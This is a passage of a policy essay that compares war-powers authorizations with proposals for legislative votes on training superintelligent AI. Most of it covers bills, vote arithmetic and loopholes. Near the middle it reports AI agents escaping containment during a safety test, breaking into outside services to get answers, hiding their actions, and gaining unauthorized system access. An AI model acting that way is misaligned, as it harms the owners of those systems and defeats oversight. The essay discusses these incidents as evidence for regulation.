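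Because Congress left the decision to Bush, members had less reason to study the evidence, and they had no further say when Blix reported in February and March. Ramsey and Waxman (2023), in *Delegating War Powers*, wonder whether members would have examined the intelligence more carefully if they had had to decide on war themselves, though they admit that nobody can prove it. British MPs did decide directly, two days before the invasion, and most still voted yes, which suggests that a late vote is not enough if the evidence is bad and troops are already waiting.

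### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later the Navy reported a second attack. The commander on the scene soon cabled that many of the reported contacts looked doubtful, but Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes and asked Congress for a resolution.

Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, later studied the agency's records and concluded that the second attack never happened. He also found that the NSA had not given Johnson's officials a complete and objective account of its intercepts. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* says in its headline that analysts made the intercepts "fit the claim" of an attack. Johnson and his officials may therefore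 have been badly informed themselves when they reported to Congress, as Blair probably was in 2002.

Hanyok published his study in a classified journal in early 2001, and NSA released it in 2005, 41 years after the vote. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes government documents, connects the decision to declassify it with publicity comparing Tonkin to the flawed intelligence on Iraq. NSA's director of policy disputed some of Hanyok's statements in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) but accepted that he had strengthened the case that there was no second attack. Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

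The resolution was also very broad. Congress supported "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression, and declared the United States ready, as the president determined, to defend any state covered by the region's defense treaty. The resolution would expire when the president decided the area was secure, or earlier if Congress ended it by concurrent resolution. The House passed it by 416 to 0 after 40 minutes of debate, and the Senate by 88 to 2 after nine hours. Hanyok wrote in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that it gave Johnson the "carte blanche" he had wanted.

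Wayne Morse, one of the two senators who voted against the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, called it a "predated declaration of war". Most members of Congress apparently did not expect a long war, but Presidents Johnson and Nixon cited the resolution and their own claimed constitutional powers to justify fighting with hundreds of thousands of troops in Vietnam and neighboring countries.

Congress repealed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution in 1971, but Nixon did not withdraw from Vietnam, as Barrow (2026) recounts in *Congress realizes maybe it's a bad idea to let presidents declare war*. With the troops already there, a president could claim that he had to keep fighting to protect them.

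### How open-ended votes became normal

Ramsey and Waxman find that broad resolutions authorizing force are fairly recent. Before the Cold War, by their count, Congress formally recognized a state of war seven times and let the president decide whether to use force only five times. Those five resolutions were mostly narrow and depended on particular events. In 1839, for instance, Congress allowed force to defend disputed territory on the Maine border. It had refused Andrew Jackson similar authority against France and Mexico.

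The change came with the Taiwan resolution that Dwight Eisenhower obtained in 1955. He got a similar one for the Middle East in 1957, although Senator William Fulbright objected that Congress was signing a "blank check in perpetuity". In 1964 Johnson's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, cited both resolutions as precedents for Tonkin. Fulbright, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, steered the Tonkin resolution through the Senate.

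| Authorization | Force it allowed | End date | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan, 1955 | Defending Taiwan and nearby territory | When the president found the area secure | No president used it; Congress repealed it about 20 years later |
| Middle East, 1957 | Helping states there against attack by a communist-controlled country | When the president found the area secure, or by concurrent resolution | No president used it; still law |
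| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Repelling attacks and defending Southeast Asian states | When the president found the area secure, or by concurrent resolution | Vietnam War; Congress repealed it in 1971 |
| Iraq, 1991 | Enforcing UN resolutions on Kuwait | None | Gulf War; Congress repealed it in 2025 |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Fighting those responsible and those who harbored them | None | Afghanistan and later conflicts; still law |
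| Iraq, 2002 | Defending against the threat from Iraq and enforcing UN resolutions | None | Iraq War; Congress repealed it in 2025 |

The Middle East resolution is still in force more than three decades after the Soviet Union dissolved. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, is leading an effort to repeal it, according to KSL's *Sen. Mike Lee spearheads effort to repeal the country's oldest military authorization*.

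Every large American war between Korea and the 2026 war with Iran rested on a resolution of this kind. Ramsey and Waxman therefore think that how Congress authorizes war may matter more than whether it must. In 1991, the Senate approved force against Iraq by only 52 to 47. Representative Lee Hamilton complained that the resolution gave the president "unlimited discretion to start a war in circumstances that cannot be foreseen". Ramsey and Waxman doubt that the Senate would have voted for a firm decision to go to war, at least without giving diplomacy more time.

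Courts have not set a limit on how open-ended an authorization can be. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers, their relatives and members of Congress sued President Bush, arguing in part that Congress could not give away its power to declare war. A federal appeals court refused to intervene in *Doe v. Bush* (2003). It suggested that courts might have a case to decide if Congress gave a president absolute discretion to start wars, but said the Iraq resolution did not go that far.

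Broad authority has uses, such as the deterrence Eisenhower wanted over Taiwan. Ramsey and Waxman also warn that if Congress could only order a war or forbid it, presidents might bypass it more often. William Rehnquist, later chief justice, argued in 1970 that such a rule would prevent Congress from keeping more control by giving limited approval. These are good reasons to let the president decide when to use force, but they don't explain why an authorization should have no end date. Congress could set one, as the Bundestag does, without reducing the president's flexibility in the crisis at hand.

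### Sixty words

On 14 September 2001, Congress authorized the president to use force against "those nations, organizations, or persons he determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the September 11 attacks, or harbored those who did. The operative sentence of the 2001 AUMF is 60 words long. Only Representative Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, voted against the resolution. Some members believed it was narrower than the Tonkin resolution, and in one respect it was, because every target needed a connection to the attacks.

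But the president judged whether that connection existed, and it grew thinner. Government lawyers read the text to cover "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that is not in its 60 words. Congress later used the phrase in a law on detaining prisoners, which made that reading harder to dispute. From 2014 the government applied the authorization to the Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch but had since broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting it. Presidents have cited the authorization for air strikes on the Islamic State in Iraq, Syria and Libya, according to Task & Purpose's *As Congress tries to claw back power*.

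In 2020 Trump's administration also cited the 2002 Iraq authorization for the strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, almost 17 years after the fall of Saddam's government. The House then voted repeatedly to repeal the authorization, but Trump opposed the repeal and the Republican Senate did not take it up. In 2023 the Senate passed a repeal of both Iraq authorizations, but it did not become law either. In 2025 both chambers put repeals in their versions of the annual defense policy bill, and Trump signed the final bill on 18 December without publicly commenting on the repeals. Senator Tim Kaine, who sponsored them, called them "the beginning of Congress starting to take this seriously". They were the first since the repeal of the Tonkin Gulf resolution, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025).

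The 2001 AUMF is still in force. Representatives Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, have proposed repealing it. Dixon (2026) argues in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations have stretched it beyond any reasonable reading to fight a worldwide war with no foreseeable end. But Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel under Bush, calls it "not terribly important today" in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* (2026).

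Recent events mostly support Goldsmith. Trump went to war with Iran without authorization from Congress, and presidents can cite self-defense or their constitutional powers for smaller strikes. But the language of 2001 is still useful to them. When Trump's administration began bombing suspected drug boats in 2025, Pete Hegseth told reporters that a cartel was "no different than al-Qaida". Senator Rand Paul, a Republican critic of the strikes, said that the administration's answer to why the people on the boats were terrorists was "Because we said they're terrorists."

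### Why a mistaken yes can be worse than no vote

Under Justice Jackson's framework, a yes vote adds to a president's legal power even if the evidence behind it was false. An authorization also exempts a war from the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution. The 2001 authorization therefore helped Barack Obama fight the Islamic State without a new vote. Without it, he would have needed a different argument after 60 days, as he did over Libya.

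An authorization without an end date also means that Congress must act to withdraw its approval rather than to renew it, and a president who wants to keep his authority can veto a repeal. Repeal can be slow even when hardly anyone defends the law. Congress repealed the 2002 Iraq authorization six years after the House first voted to do so, and only after the president had stopped objecting.

Legislators who share responsibility for a war also have a reason not to learn that they were wrong. Between June and October 2003, as the search in Iraq turned up no weapons, the Commons voted three times against opposition motions for an independent inquiry into the intelligence. A government with a large majority usually defeats such motions anyway, but MPs who had voted for the war were also protecting their own judgment. Blair agreed to an inquiry in early 2004, after Bush had decided to set up his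 own.

But needing support in Parliament gave Blair more reason to publish a dossier and a legal answer. The Iraq Inquiry observed that once no weapons turned up, people judged the government's honesty by the dossier and its statements to MPs. A prime minister who went to war without a vote could have kept his reasons vague, leaving later investigators less to check. Having that public record was a benefit, though it came too late to affect the decision.

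### Whether voters punish the vote

Defenders of recorded votes answer that the public can punish legislators who approve a bad war. The careers of legislators who supported the Iraq war provide mixed evidence for this.

In Britain, voters had the information in time, because the government published Goldsmith's advice of 7 March 2003 a week before the general election of May 2005, after journalists had obtained parts of it. Labour still won, but its majority fell by about 100 seats, and Iraq was one of the main reasons. Blair remained prime minister for another two years.

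Hillary Clinton's vote for the 2002 Iraq war authorization hurt her in the 2008 Democratic primaries, which she lost to Barack Obama, an early opponent of the war. Senator Joe Lieberman, who had defended the resolution in debate, lost his party's 2006 primary to an antiwar candidate but kept his seat as an independent. Joe Biden also voted for it and became president. Clinton and others later said they had meant to give Bush more leverage to get inspectors back into Iraq. They could make that defense because the resolution left the decision on war to Bush, which also made it harder for voters to hold members of Congress responsible.

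Voting against a war did not reliably protect legislators' seats either. Morse and Ernest Gruening, the only senators to vote against the Tonkin resolution, both lost their seats in 1968, when the war was already unpopular. Lincoln Chafee, the only Republican senator to oppose the Iraq resolution, lost his in 2006 as voters turned against his party over the war. Susan Collins of Maine voted for the Iraq war and kept winning elections for 18 years. In 2026 she consistently voted to stop the Iran war, as Murray reports, and lost. Barbara Lee, who had a safer seat, kept it for more than two decades after voting against the 2001 authorization of force.

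Many other things decided these elections, but voters seem to have punished parties and leaders more than individual members for their votes. That gives a member little reason to oppose a war started by a president of his own party. Voters can still influence members who fear for their seats. Before the 2026 midterms, Republican Senate candidates in Michigan and Iowa called for a swift end to the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, attributed the pressure on them to fuel prices. A war that went badly without raising voters' bills might create much less pressure.

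### Evidence about an AI system

Legislators voting on whether to permit a superintelligence could have less independent evidence than MPs had in 2003, when UN inspectors were reporting in public. Much of what outsiders know about an advanced AI system comes from the company that built it, which would also be the one seeking approval. A government that also wanted approval, perhaps to stay ahead of China, would have little reason to repeat the company's doubts, and its summary for members could overstate the test results, as Blair's foreword overstated the intelligence on Iraq. If the law were loosely worded, members might think they were approving one system on the evidence in front of them, while officials later applied it to much more capable successors that nobody had tested when they voted.

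## How a vote on superintelligence would resemble and differ from a war vote

On 19 November 2026, almost nine months into the war with Iran, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, voted against a resolution to end it. He accepted that voters had sent his party a message about ending the war, but argued that the current operation did not meet the legal definition of hostilities, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026). The article put the cost of the war by then at $48.3 billion.

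Senators on both sides of that argument knew that American forces had been bombing Iran, but a legislature that had to authorize superintelligence might not know that anyone had started building it.

### An act with no visible start

From the outside, a data center training a superintelligence would look much like one training an ordinary model. The developer may not know which it has trained until its staff test the result, and a finished model can become more capable when someone adds tools or better software around it. A legal test would also be hard to draft. Computers have beaten people at certain specialized tasks for decades, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out, so regulators would have to decide how much improvement, across how many abilities, is unacceptable.

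The two main bills therefore also regulate earlier steps. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill depends on how much computing power a developer uses. ControlAI's draft of Alex Sobel's bill would instead make it a crime to do certain kinds of work, namely work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, such as the ability to break into computer systems independently. An improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase. If someone's work has produced one, the court would presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence, and good intentions would not be a defence.

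This mostly solves the problem of the lack of a clear start, because a developer can commit the offence long before any superintelligence exists. But the offence is very broad. Companies improve their models' hacking skills partly to find security flaws before criminals do, and a strict prosecutor could treat much of that work as a crime.

An incident that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in July 2026 shows how much the wording matters. More than a thousand of its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

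The first summary of the Sanders–Casar bill covered systems that match people across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's agents met that test because their attack took planning, programming and deception. But success at one hacking task is poor evidence of how they would perform in medicine or law. The release that accompanied the bill three weeks later, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, would weaken the argument further because it requires a system to exceed people "across most domains". The agents fit better under another part of the summary, which has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorized cyberattacks. Officials who classed the agents as merely dangerous would have OpenAI modify them, but those who classed them as superintelligent would have them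 destroyed.

The agents would probably not count as a superintelligence under the British draft either. Its definition depends on whether a system could defeat the state's authorities, and breaking into a private company falls far short of making the police or the armed forces ineffective. The agents' developer might still have committed an offence if it had done the work in Britain, because independent hacking is a precursor skill.

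Trump's order that government documents call AI "super intelligence" has made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he thinks "artificial" makes AI "sound fake". The federal body that tests AI models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press.

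The new name would not bring ordinary chatbots under a ban, because courts apply the definition in the statute. But if Congress banned superintelligence and later funded "super intelligence" research, government lawyers could argue that Congress had approved what it had banned, much as they treated the Kosovo appropriation as consent to the war. A clause allowing only an express repeal to end the ban would help, as would a defined term that officials don't use for anything else.

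### Companies instead of an army

The head of an AI company who broke a ban would risk prison, while a president who ignores the 60-day limit risks a lost vote and perhaps a lawsuit. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would need a licence to develop or distribute the most advanced models and a separate approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). A new department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it.

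According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the sponsors also propose what they call a "corporate death penalty", which would let a court dissolve the company. Some offenders could lose the right to work in the AI industry for ten years. Under the British draft, a court could fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued.

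A licensing law for superintelligence backed by criminal penalties would be much stronger on paper than anything in the War Powers Resolution. But officials who answer to the president would grant the licences and decide whom to prosecute, and the president could pardon anyone convicted of a federal crime. The penalties would restrain a company that defied the government, but they would do much less if the president wanted the system built. War powers laws have also failed when the president wanted to act.

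Licences would help even less if the military or an intelligence agency built the system itself, since the government would be both applicant and regulator. The British draft tries to deal with this by binding the Crown.

### What a legislature can take back

The Bundestag can recall soldiers, and the American bombing of Cambodia stopped on the date Congress had set. Similarly, a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but not a copy that someone else holds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help, and some companies publish their weights.

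AI models have already acted outside the places where their developers meant to confine them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also accessed four other online services, and MeriTalk lists several more incidents. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests, and a Meta model hacked another company after someone set up a test wrongly.

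In these cases the models reached other people's systems, but MeriTalk does not describe any model copying its weights to an outside machine, so the companies could presumably still shut the models down. The incidents are stronger evidence that tests can go wrong than that an escaped system would be impossible to recall. Still, a legislature couldn't safely assume that a much more capable system would stay where its developer put it.

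The closest equivalent to deployed troops is a trained model. When MPs voted on Iraq, British forces were already deployed, and Tony Blair could present a no vote as a retreat. A company with a finished model could make a similar argument, because it has spent the money, investors are waiting, and a rival may be about to release something comparable.

Legislators could take more time over a vote on superintelligence than MPs could over the Iraq war in 2003. An army waiting in the desert is expensive to maintain and exposed to attack, so governments press for a quick decision. A model could be stored for a year while members examined it, provided it was protected from theft, and most of the pressure to hurry would be commercial.

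That advantage disappears if the company uses the model internally while it waits. Developers already use their models to help build the next ones, so a single vote before public release could come after the model had helped train its successor. An authorization rule would need one vote before training and another before the model leaves the site or does any work for its developer.

### O'Keefe's proposal for government AI

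The most developed proposal for votes on individual AI systems concerns the government's own use of them. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress ban AI by default in government work where abuse would be most dangerous, then approve particular systems one at a time. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States as candidates for the ban.

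O'Keefe argues that the soldiers and civil servants who now do this work have their own values, must obey the law, and fear prosecution, so some of them will resist an illegal order. The government could build AI systems that obey every instruction and leave no trace of having done so. One system might eventually do the work of a whole department, and he reasons that its design would then matter as much as the choice of department head, whom the Senate already has to confirm.

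The procedure has five steps:

1. Congress lists the protected uses and forbids AI in them unless a statute allows it.
2. The same law approves two things in advance. One is narrow AI, which is unlikely to replace large numbers of officials, and the other is the testing and development of new systems.
3. Agencies build and test a prototype, with a generous budget so that companies will take part even though Congress may refuse the result.
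4. The president sends Congress a proposal. It describes the system and its safeguards, reports the test results, and specifies who may use it, for what, and which later changes are allowed.
5. Congress negotiates, amends the proposal and passes an ordinary law for that system. The ban stays in place for everything else.

Officials who willfully broke the ban, and companies that willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. For riskier systems, Congress could set an end date for its approval, require frequent reports, and make the approval lapse if any condition is broken. O'Keefe compares the ban to the Posse Comitatus Act, which already requires express authority from Congress or the Constitution before regular troops can be used for domestic law enforcement.

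O'Keefe expects critics to ask why anyone should give more work to a polarized Congress that struggles to pass laws. He calls the concern reasonable, but he thinks letting the executive automate itself without closer oversight would be disastrous. He points out that early Congresses set exact troop numbers and daily rations, and that Congress still takes part in major weapons purchases. He would also create an office with its own technical experts, including separate staff for the majority and minority parties, so that members need not rely on the executive for information.

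These replies show that Congress could judge individual systems if it chose to, but not that it would vote on them. O'Keefe admits that new staff are unlikely to "wake Congress from its current slumber". Under his plan, gridlock would leave the government without useful tools, which he seems to accept as a trade-off for the check.

The proposal covers only government use, so a private company could still train and sell any system. O'Keefe can approve testing in advance because the harm he fears comes from officials misusing a finished system. Training or testing a superintelligence could itself cause the harm, so a ban that permanently exempted both would let a developer finish the dangerous part before anyone voted.

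### The vote arithmetic

If the president wants something to go ahead and every member of Congress votes, the number of members needed to stop it depends on whether it is allowed or prohibited unless Congress acts.

| | Disapproval | Prior approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Congress has to pass | A law to stop the act | A law to permit it |
| Senators who can defeat that law | 34, by upholding the president's veto | 41, by filibuster |
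| Representatives who can defeat it | 146, by upholding the veto | 218, by voting no |
| If the law fails | The act continues | The act remains illegal |

Whether Congress must pass a law to authorize action or to stop it, opponents of that law need only one chamber to block it. To disapprove, Congress must pass a measure and then override the veto. Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn’t actually constrain presidents* (2026) describes this as Congress having "to stop something it never approved in the first place".

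The 2026 votes on Iran show the difference. Two CBS News reports, *Senate votes down effort to restrict Trump's Iran war powers* and *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*, give the March and July figures. The last two columns of the table adjust for the number of members who voted, except for the filibuster, which 41 senators can always sustain.

| Vote in 2026 | For withdrawal | Against | Needed to override a veto | Needed to refuse an authorization |
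| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate, March | 47 | 53 | 67 | 41 |
| Senate, 23 June | 50 | 48 | 66 | 41 |
| House, 23 July | 214 | 208 | 282 | 211 |
| Senate, 23 July | 47 | 49 | 64 | 41 |
| House, 15 September | 220 | 204 | 283 | 212 |
| Senate, 19 November | 48 | 51 | 66 | 41 |

In all six votes, the war's opponents had more than enough members to refuse an authorization, but they never came within 15 votes of overriding a veto. On these numbers, they could have refused to authorize the war beforehand, even though they could not end it.

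Some of the members who voted to withdraw from the war might have authorized a short campaign in February, so their votes don't show that they would have refused to authorize the war beforehand. Without the filibuster, which a Senate majority can change when it wants to, Trump would probably have won an authorization in March, because 53 senators were on his side and the House had not yet turned against the war. But if that authorization had lasted six months, he would have needed a renewal in September, and by then the House had voted against the war twice. Prior approval would have restrained him most if it had come with an end date.

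Suppose that in early 2027 a company asks to train one very large system, Trump supports the request, all Republicans vote with him and all Democrats vote against it. This is a simplification, since nobody knows whether votes on AI will follow party lines. Democrats will have a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

If training is legal until Congress stops it, the company can proceed. AI bills have no equivalent of the fast procedure for war powers resolutions, so the 44 Republican senators could filibuster a bill to stop the training. If the bill passed anyway, they could uphold the president's veto. If the company instead needed Congress's approval before training, the House would reject its request by about 86 votes.

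Requiring prior approval can also let a minority prevail. If 56 senators wanted the system and 44 did not, the 44 could block it by filibuster. Congress could prevent that by guaranteeing every request a final vote by simple majority. Opponents would then need 51 senators to block the system, assuming the vice president breaks a tie in the president's favor.

### A model request

The draft below adapts the items in a German deployment request to the training of an AI system and adds some items from O'Keefe. The numbers are invented.

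| Item | What the request would state |
| --- | --- |
| System | One named model, its developer, its design and training data, and its permitted uses. A successor, or a model trained on its output, needs a new vote |
| Computing power | At most 10²⁷ operations, including all later fine-tuning |
| Site | One named data center, which the weights may not leave |
| Duration | 120 days, ending on a fixed calendar date |
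| Tests | Independent evaluators test the model every 30 days and report to the legislature. Any use of the model, inside or outside the company, needs a second vote |
| Grounds for recall | Training stops at once if the model resists shutdown, reaches outside systems without permission or can do AI research on its own, or if the developer withholds results |

Inspectors could check three of these limits against one another. A site that can perform 10²⁰ operations per second needs 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the ceiling of 10²⁷. Running at full speed for all 120 days would exceed the ceiling by less than 4 percent. A site ten times as fast would reach the ceiling in about 12 days and could go far past it before the mandate ended, so members would have to know the site's capacity before they voted. ControlAI's draft would supply that figure for Britain by requiring registered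 computing providers to report their total capacity and their largest users.

Members would need evaluators independent of the developer for the tests. A US Senate bill, S. 2938, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days to help Congress assess the risks of superintelligence, according to Congress Docket. That would be better than relying on the developer. But the department answers to the president, who may want the system built, so O'Keefe wants experts whom Congress controls.

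Members would also have to decide whether they could amend the terms. The Bundestag cannot, but O'Keefe would let Congress do so. For superintelligence, the German rule seems safer in one way, because a developer's allies could not weaken the tests in a late amendment. But it would also prevent cautious members from strengthening them.

### Redefinition

A developer could avoid requesting authorization by arguing that its system is advanced but not superintelligent, and so falls outside the ban. It could also split the work into 20 training runs of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, each just below the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵, and combine the results. The total would be 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, or 18 times the threshold. To prevent this, the law would have to count all the computing power that goes into a system, including what was used to train earlier models it builds on.

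A fixed threshold also becomes weaker as methods improve. If developers got the same abilities from a hundredth of the operations, the model in the draft request would take only 10²⁵ operations, and a slightly smaller one would not require a vote. Officials would then have to lower the threshold, but those who can lower it can usually raise it too. Under S. 2938, any change to the computing definition would need Congress's approval. That stops an official who is friendly to developers from exempting the largest systems, but it also delays a cautious official who wants to cover more of them. A better rule would let officials tighten the definition on their own and require a vote to loosen it. The British draft does roughly the reverse for its precursor lists, since both Houses must approve additions.

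No threshold will cover every case, so someone has to settle the doubtful ones. A court that extended the German approach to AI would ask whether there was tangible evidence that a training run could produce a superintelligence, and would resolve doubts in the legislature's favor. Judges would need expert help to answer that question, and experts disagree about it.

### Completion before the vote

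A developer could also train a system first and ask for authorization afterwards. It might train abroad, claim to have misjudged the model's capabilities, or finish in the months after the law passes but before it takes effect. Members would then have to choose between approving and destroying a finished system worth billions.

The German rules are weakest here, since the government owed parliament only an explanation once the Nafurah rescue was over. A finished model is different because it still exists and is still dangerous, and a vote can still decide what happens to it. The law should therefore rule out retrospective approval for any system trained without permission. Otherwise a developer might reasonably bet that members would not throw away a working system, especially one that seemed safe in tests.

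Under the Sanders and Casar bill, as summarized, the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Under the British draft, a court would order the destruction after a conviction, unless investigators needed to keep specified items. A criminal trial can take years, so the authorities would need the power to seize the weights at the start. A ban cannot stop a later legislature from changing the law to save a particular model, but it can make the model's supporters pass a new law in public.

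### Ignoring an expired term

On day 121 the developer in the example has no permission to continue. It could argue that pausing training stopped the clock, or that the remaining work is maintenance and not training. The Trump administration made similar arguments about Iran, first over the April ceasefire and again in July, when it notified Congress that military action had restarted on 7 July, as though a separate operation had begun.

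The draft request avoids the argument about the clock by using a calendar date, which a pause does not change. The argument about maintenance is harder to prevent because some work on a finished system is harmless. O'Keefe would allow changes that improve security or the user interface. The law could list such changes and treat everything else as training.

Enforcement would still be the main difficulty. A company can lose its electricity supply or its access to chips, and its executives can go to prison. The British draft counts each further day of work on a banned system as a new offence. A private developer that faced an unfriendly government would probably stop. But if the president wanted the work to continue, he could choose not to enforce the penalties, and members of Congress would almost certainly lack standing to sue. Congress could reduce his control by requiring the data center's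 owner to cut off power when the date passes, even if no official orders it. An owner who kept supplying power would then be breaking the law, and a later administration could prosecute if the time limit for charges had not run out and nobody had been pardoned.

### A minority's veto

A default ban lets a minority of legislators keep something illegal even when most want to allow it. With the filibuster, 41 of 100 senators voting together could block every request for authorization. Supporters of superintelligence could fairly ask why those 41 should decide whether anyone may build a technology that might cure diseases.

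One answer is that every default lets some minority block a change the majority wants. Without a ban, 34 senators and the president can keep development legal against the wishes of everyone else in Congress. But opponents of a ban have a point that the filibuster adds an obstacle, and a ban by default could work without it. Germany has managed with simple majorities for military deployments. Guaranteeing a majority vote on each request would keep the default while preventing 41 senators from blocking approval. People who want "strong public buy-in" might prefer the higher bar, but they should argue for it openly, since the filibuster exists for other reasons and may not last.

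The stronger defense of a default ban is that a legislature can correct a wrong refusal by approving a later request, but may be unable to correct a wrong approval. This argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm a delay would do. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the Sanders–Casar bill, told the Associated Press that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times. Someone who thought a good outcome far more likely could accept the rest of the argument and still oppose the ban.

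A ban could also prevent researchers from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it, which would make it effectively permanent even if a clause allows requests. Scientists would need to study fairly capable systems to show that a more capable one would be safe. Under the British draft, it is no defence that the forbidden work was part of research for another purpose.

Small successive requests would help with this. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has described raising the limits on AI gradually as safety methods improve, while Sanders wants a permanent ban. A legislature could take a middle course by approving a system slightly larger than the last and reading its test results before considering the next. Some supporters of the bill might accept that. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who backs it in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that a ban would be positive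 "for the foreseeable future", which suggests he would be willing to reconsider it later.

Approval could become routine. The Bundestag never refused a renewal in its first two decades of voting on deployments, and legislators who had approved ten AI systems without incident might not look closely at the eleventh.

### Other countries

The objection that a single legislature cannot bind other states applies more strongly to superintelligence than to war. When Turkey's parliament refused to let American forces invade Iraq from its territory, the invasion went ahead, but Turkey stayed out of the war. A country that refused to authorize superintelligence would gain much less, because a dangerous system built elsewhere could still harm it.

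The effect of a vote depends on which developers it covers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies, so a ban passed by Congress would cover much of the world's most advanced AI development. A British ban would cover work in Britain, including Google DeepMind's in London, but it could not stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

The American and British sponsors accept that they need other countries. Sanders and Casar would use export controls and agreements with allies to prevent development abroad. One stated purpose of the British draft is to secure "demonstrable progress" towards an international prohibition. Andy Burnham hopes to agree his compact with the G20 in November 2027, but Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so the United States seems unlikely to sign anything binding before he leaves office.

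Legislators who voted in the meantime would have to judge how close foreign rivals were, and a government that wanted a yes would have good reason to exaggerate their progress. The request should therefore include an independent estimate of rival programs, just as MPs in 2003 had Hans Blix's public reports on Iraq. If the estimate showed that a rival was close, members could approve one system for 120 days without lifting the ban.
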